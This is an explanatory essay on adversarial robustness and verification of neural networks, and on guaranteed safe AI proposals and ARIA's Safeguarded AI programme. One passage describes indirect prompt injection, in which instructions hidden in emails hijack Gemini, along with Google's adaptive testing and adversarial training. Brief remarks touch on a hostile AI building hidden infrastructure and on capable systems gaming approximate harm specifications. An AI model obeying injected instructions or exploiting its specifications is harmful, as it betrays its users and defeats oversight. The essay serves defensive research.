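Gilmer and colleagues treated adversarial examples as a security question and asked what a real attacker can do. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop or reframe the picture to get past a copyright filter, as long as viewers tolerate it. A spammer composes an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. None of them has to start from a given picture and change it imperceptibly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. They accepted that stealth sometimes helps an attacker, and that researchers may have reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations.

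They also argued that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

Kohli's group could answer much of this criticism, because malicious attackers were not its main concern. Uesato and colleagues treated adversarial risk as a manageable stand-in for worst-case failure in general. If the perturbations are small enough that the correct label cannot change, a computer can search for failures without a person judging each image.

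Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) challenged that assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change alters what an image shows but the model's answer stays the same. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that radius so that people would read them differently. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on 12% of those the researchers altered by hand, which is no better than chance.

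The proof was valid, but the specification required the same answer for every image within the radius, including some that showed a different digit.

A better choice of radius does not solve the problem. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people assign a given image to another class. If the radius is below ε*, larger changes that people would consider harmless can still fool the model. If it is above ε*, a model that meets the specification must get some images wrong. Avoiding both problems requires a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as classification, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Kohli had made much the same point informally when he said that nobody has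 an equation for a cat.

The experiment used simple digits and a very large radius, because digits were the only images on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. The authors predicted that the same conflict would appear elsewhere as models improved. It appeared four years later at the standard CIFAR-10 radius. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which attacks had succeeded against their best network and showed them to three people and to GPT-4, which can read images. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

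| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Estimated human average | 90.5% | 96.5% |

The three people were all members of the research team, and the human estimate assumes that they would have been right on every image the model got right. Still, the table shows that an error in the benchmark accounted for only part of the model's shortfall from a perfect score. After correcting for it, the model remains 17 points below estimated human performance. Small perturbations were too narrow a target, and researchers have still not made models reliably robust to them.

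Training a network on a different narrow set of changes does not solve the problem. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images covered by geometric masks, it became robust to masks of new shapes but not new colours. Six people given a similar test scored above 93% even with the most opaque masks.

### The group's wider specifications

Kohli and colleagues had called small perturbations a testbed in 2019, and by then the group was already working on other properties. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, considered three:

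- **Physical laws.** A network predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum that loses energy to friction. Its predicted energy must never exceed the current energy, *mgh* + ½*ml*²ω², where *m* is the mass, *g* gravity, *h* the height, *l* the length and ω the angular speed.
- **Errors that matter later.** A system reads handwritten amounts and adds them up. Misreading one digit is acceptable if the expected error in the total stays below a limit.
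- **The meaning of labels.** A car's vision system may confuse a dog with a cat, but not a tree with another car. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is how serious it is to mistake *i* for *j*, the average seriousness, Σⱼ *d*(*i*, *j*) *P*(*j*|*x*), must stay below a limit for every permitted input *x*.

Earlier verifiers could handle only specifications that are linear in the network's outputs, but the ones here contain squares, products and exponentials. The group enclosed each nonlinear function in a simpler region. For instance, an exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its end points. As with the group's earlier verifier, an efficient solver then searches for the largest violation in the enlarged region.

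In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues moved from images to text. Their classifiers had to give a film review or news story the same label after a few typing errors, and the review classifiers also had to keep the label when words were replaced with synonyms. One eight-token sentence has 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors, even if each wrong letter must be next to the correct one on the keyboard.

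Text classifiers turn each word or character into a list of numbers, so each variant of a sentence is a point in space. The group enclosed these points in a tighter shape than a box, which would be far too big because it would also cover sentences with every word replaced at once. To build the shape, the group took each point that a single substitution can reach and moved it δ times as far from the original sentence, where δ is the number of substitutions allowed. A sentence with δ substitutions is the average of δ of these stretched points, so it lies inside the shape they span. IBP then carries the bounds through the rest of the network. The trained models lost little ordinary accuracy and gained a lot of verified accuracy.

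This verification work used small networks. Huang and colleagues chose a shallow convolutional network with a few additional layers because it was easier to train for verification. Qin and colleagues wrote that complete verifiers had not scaled beyond networks with a few thousand parameters, while incomplete ones like theirs could handle several hundred thousand. By comparison, the largest classifier in the group's 2020 study of adversarial training had 267 million parameters.

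The group also trained models to have broader properties, without proving that the models had them. In a talk, Chongli Qin described using a generative model to make realistic changes to a face, such as a different skin tone, so that adversarial training can use the worst of these changes instead of the worst noise. In a smile detector, this cut the accuracy gap between two skin-tone groups from 33% to 3.8%. Qin added that the team relied on someone with more expertise to define fairness.

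These projects show that the methods work for more than pixel noise. They are a weaker response to Tramèr and colleagues, because each needed a person to write down a formula, a list of synonyms or a generator of permitted changes. Huang and colleagues noted that their specification did not cover paraphrases.

### Language models

That difficulty is much worse with chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on attacks has moved from a flawed but well-defined problem to a poorly defined one. With images, a computer can check whether a change is within the allowed radius and whether the label is wrong. With language, no agreed distance separates harmless rewordings from harmful ones, because changing one word can reverse a request while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Whether the reply is harmful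 is also a matter of interpretation. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring little progress.

Larger language models are not consistently more robust, according to research that Zimmerli and colleagues summarise. For a model of fixed size, extra computing power currently helps the attacker more than the defender, though larger models benefit more from defensive training than smaller ones.

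Developers still use the group's practical methods. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind protects its Gemini models against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads for a user, such as an email. Its testers run automated attacks on successive versions of the model and adapt the attacks to each defence. As in 2018, defences that looked good against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. Google also trained Gemini on successful attacks, which is adversarial training applied to text instead of images. This made the model harder to manipulate but not immune, as measured by the success rate of the attacks Google tried.

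## How do proposals for guaranteed safe AI reuse specification and proof?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable, or at least for calculating a firm limit on the risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and set out what its members share. Like Kohli's group, Dalrymple and colleagues want a stated property and a proof that covers every case. Kohli's group put limits on a network's outputs over a set of inputs, while Dalrymple and colleagues want limits on the effects of a system's outputs. A DNA sequence or a piece of advice does harm only through the events that follow it, so a proof about harm needs a model of those events.

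### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then checks the system against the specification, on the assumption that the world model is right. In symbols:

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)), \qquad \psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$$

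For each state of the world in *S* and each action in *A*, the world model *m* gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system will observe (*O*). Using a set instead of a single distribution allows for Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify any particular odds. The specification ψ assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from Π and a world model from *M*. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set the acceptable risk by collective deliberation.

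The proposals sketch eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One concerns machines that make DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and to accept those that are useful for health. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, the verifier has to show that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. If the world model leaves out some way of causing disease, a sequence can be dangerous even when the proof is correct.

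Dalrymple and colleagues grade ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The numerical grades are not comparable between components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
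| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
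| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
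| 9 | – | – | A sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI call for a verifier at level 8 or above. By their definitions, Kohli's group had one in 2018, because an IBP certificate reaches level 9 by ruling out failure over the chosen inputs. However, the group's specification was only at level 3, and it had no world model.

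### Comparison with the 2019 agenda

| | Kohli's group, 2019 | Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof limits | A network's outputs over a set of inputs | Effects in a modelled world |
| What the verifier checks | The network | A policy, or each action or program that the AI produces |
| Testing | Finds failures but guarantees nothing | The same, so not enough for dangerous systems |
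| Training | Makes the network easier to verify | Any method will do if the result passes |
| Where specifications come from | Partial human statements, completed by learning from feedback | Experts, public deliberation and learning, with AI criticising drafts |
| Help from AI | Learned testers and verifiers | AI that writes proofs and world models |

The most important change is that the verifier checks what a network produces instead of the network itself, which offers a way around the failure of network verification to scale. Suppose a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker made of a few hundred lines of human-written code can confirm the proof, and nobody needs to understand the network that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding and checking a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is far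 harder to find than to recognise.

Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the seventeen authors, described what he called a toy example, in which an automated method converted a network trained to add numbers into a Python program that used the same algorithm. His team then proved in Dafny, a language for machine-checked code, that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

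Dalrymple and colleagues cite none of the group's verification papers, so the resemblance to Kohli's agenda is not evidence of influence. They cite Kohli once, as a co-author of a 2019 paper by Mao and colleagues on a system that learns visual concepts from pictures and sentences. They use it to support the idea that a specification written in logic can use a neural network to recognise things that are hard to define. This is the level 4 approach, and one possible response to Kohli's remark that nobody has an equation for a cat. The network may still misidentify cats, in which case the proof would rely on its mistakes.

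Guaranteed safe AI descends more clearly from formal methods, the field in which Kohli had worked as an intern. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first published in 2016) described a verifier with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Of the three, only Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that the division into components is new, and trace it as far back as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of 1961.

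Seshia and colleagues also proposed a way to avoid specifying what a network should see. It may be impossible to define a pedestrian mathematically, but it is easy to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object, so they would specify the whole car's behaviour and leave its object recogniser without an exact specification. The designers would work out which assumptions about the surroundings are enough to guarantee the distance, and the car would monitor those assumptions as it drove. Dalrymple and colleagues adopt the same monitoring and add a trustworthy backup controller, since switching off a car's controller in traffic is not safe.

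### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that the proposals ask for far more than formal methods have ever delivered. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the software on the Perseverance Mars lander to fail, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

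Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and modeling one would also require detailed initial measurements. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, said of DNA screening that it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

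A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the plan, because Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Both versions are in their paper. A machine that blocks a fixed list of sequences needs no model of the human body and looks feasible, but it would not stop a new pathogen. The broader version is meant to address that danger, and Dickson's objection applies to that version.

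Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general complaint. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε, the chance of failure at each step, is 0.1%, the chance of no failure is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. This helps explain why the proposals suggest approving systems for limited periods. The calculation also needs a trustworthy ε, which no proof can supply because ε is a claim about the real world.

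Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must itself have an accurate world model, so accurate models must be possible. But they want world models that people can audit, and this argument doesn't show that people could extract or understand the AI's model. Their best reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, although they could still be false.

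People are especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid predicting them by requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in a broad set. Seshia and colleagues had already warned that this approach would probably raise too many false alarms in city traffic, where no route is provably safe if any nearby driver might swerve at any moment.

Steve Omohundro, another of the seventeen authors, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued mainly that engineers need not verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is also a fair answer to some theoretical objections. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Like the similar result for neural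 networks, this concerns the hardest cases, which a designer can try to avoid.

Another commenter accepted that a programmer could prove a lot about a program's own behaviour, but asked how anyone could prove that it won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would have to cover every way the rest of the internet can break. Omohundro narrowed the goal, saying he was focused on protecting infrastructure with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. When a commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build hidden infrastructure of its own, he agreed that the problem was potentially huge.

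### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition, based on work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. It assigns each outcome a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and sets a default utility *d* for what is normal in the situation. An event that causes outcome *o* is harmful if

$$u(o) < d \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o')$$

where *o*′ is the outcome that some alternative event would have caused. Suppose a chatbot advises a patient to stop taking a medicine and the patient's health ends up at 0.4, when different advice would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the advice was harmful. If the default is 0.3, because doctors expected the patient to be very ill anyway, the same advice with the same result was not.

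The definition is precise, but someone still has to supply the utilities and the default, and the verdict can depend entirely on them. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a starting point and warn that an approximate definition may fail when a capable system optimises against it, because the system can find outcomes that satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. The specification for the certified digit classifier in the previous section had a similar fault on a small scale.

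### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to developing these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple led the programme from its launch until Nora Ammann, who also signed the 2024 paper, replaced him as director. He remains an adviser.

The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use those tools, and trials in physical systems such as energy grids. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, successful trials were also meant to build political agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

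ARIA abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead. ARIA later dropped a second round of trials in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said progress in AI had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

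Eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents, as well as code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also funded six teams to study social questions, including how specifications can reflect public values. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The main product, an open-source toolkit in which many AI agents can write and check proofs, is still being built and is due by the end of 2027. It would partly provide the public verification tools that Kohli and colleagues wanted in 2019.

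The new focus suits formal methods better because programs, unlike patients or societies, have precise meanings. Network verification keeps a smaller role. Ammann's list of ways to certify a system includes branch and bound and abstract interpretation (IBP is a simple form of abstract interpretation). The toolkit is meant to cover systems that contain neural networks, such as a power grid controller.

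Ammann also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open research problem. Dickson had asked how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in the proof, or that an online chatbot is the one its developer verified. ARIA's plan includes research into how outsiders could confirm that a proof applies to a particular system, if possible without revealing the system's secrets.

### Machine-written proofs

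AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, shows how checking outputs works in practice. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025, with Kohli as one of many co-authors. A neural network proposes proof steps in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and learns from the proofs that pass. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A second system solved a fourth, and their combined score reached silver-medal standard.

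The network has no certificate of robustness, but it doesn't need one because Lean rejects any bad step it proposes, and the only loss is computing time. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, and people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

AI has since produced a far longer proof. The publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had certified it the next day after several independent checks. In 2024 Omohundro relayed a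 forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and this proof goes well beyond that. But Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs and saw modelling and specification as the main difficulty.

Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. A mathematician needs to trust the checker and confirm that it checked the right statement, which is short:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

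Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, *s* is a complex number and Re(*s*) is its real part. Mathematicians agree on the definition of every term, and the statement concerns only mathematics. "Cause no harm" has no comparable formal statement. To write one, somebody would have to decide whose harm counts, over what period and compared with what alternative, and then model everything the system might affect. A proof checker could confirm that a proof follows from those choices, but not whether the choices were good.

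This supports Kohli's 2019 view that specification is the more pertinent problem. He told Wiblin and Harris that even the examples used to train a network are only a partial specification of what its makers want. Ammann reaches a similar conclusion from recent progress, arguing that as AI takes over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding ways for people to write and audit specifications, such as having AI look for hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

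Kohli's view applies better to programs than to neural networks. A programmer can rewrite code until a proof succeeds, and AI now does much of that work. Most large networks still can't be made robust even to small perturbations, and a better prover can't certify a property that a network lacks.
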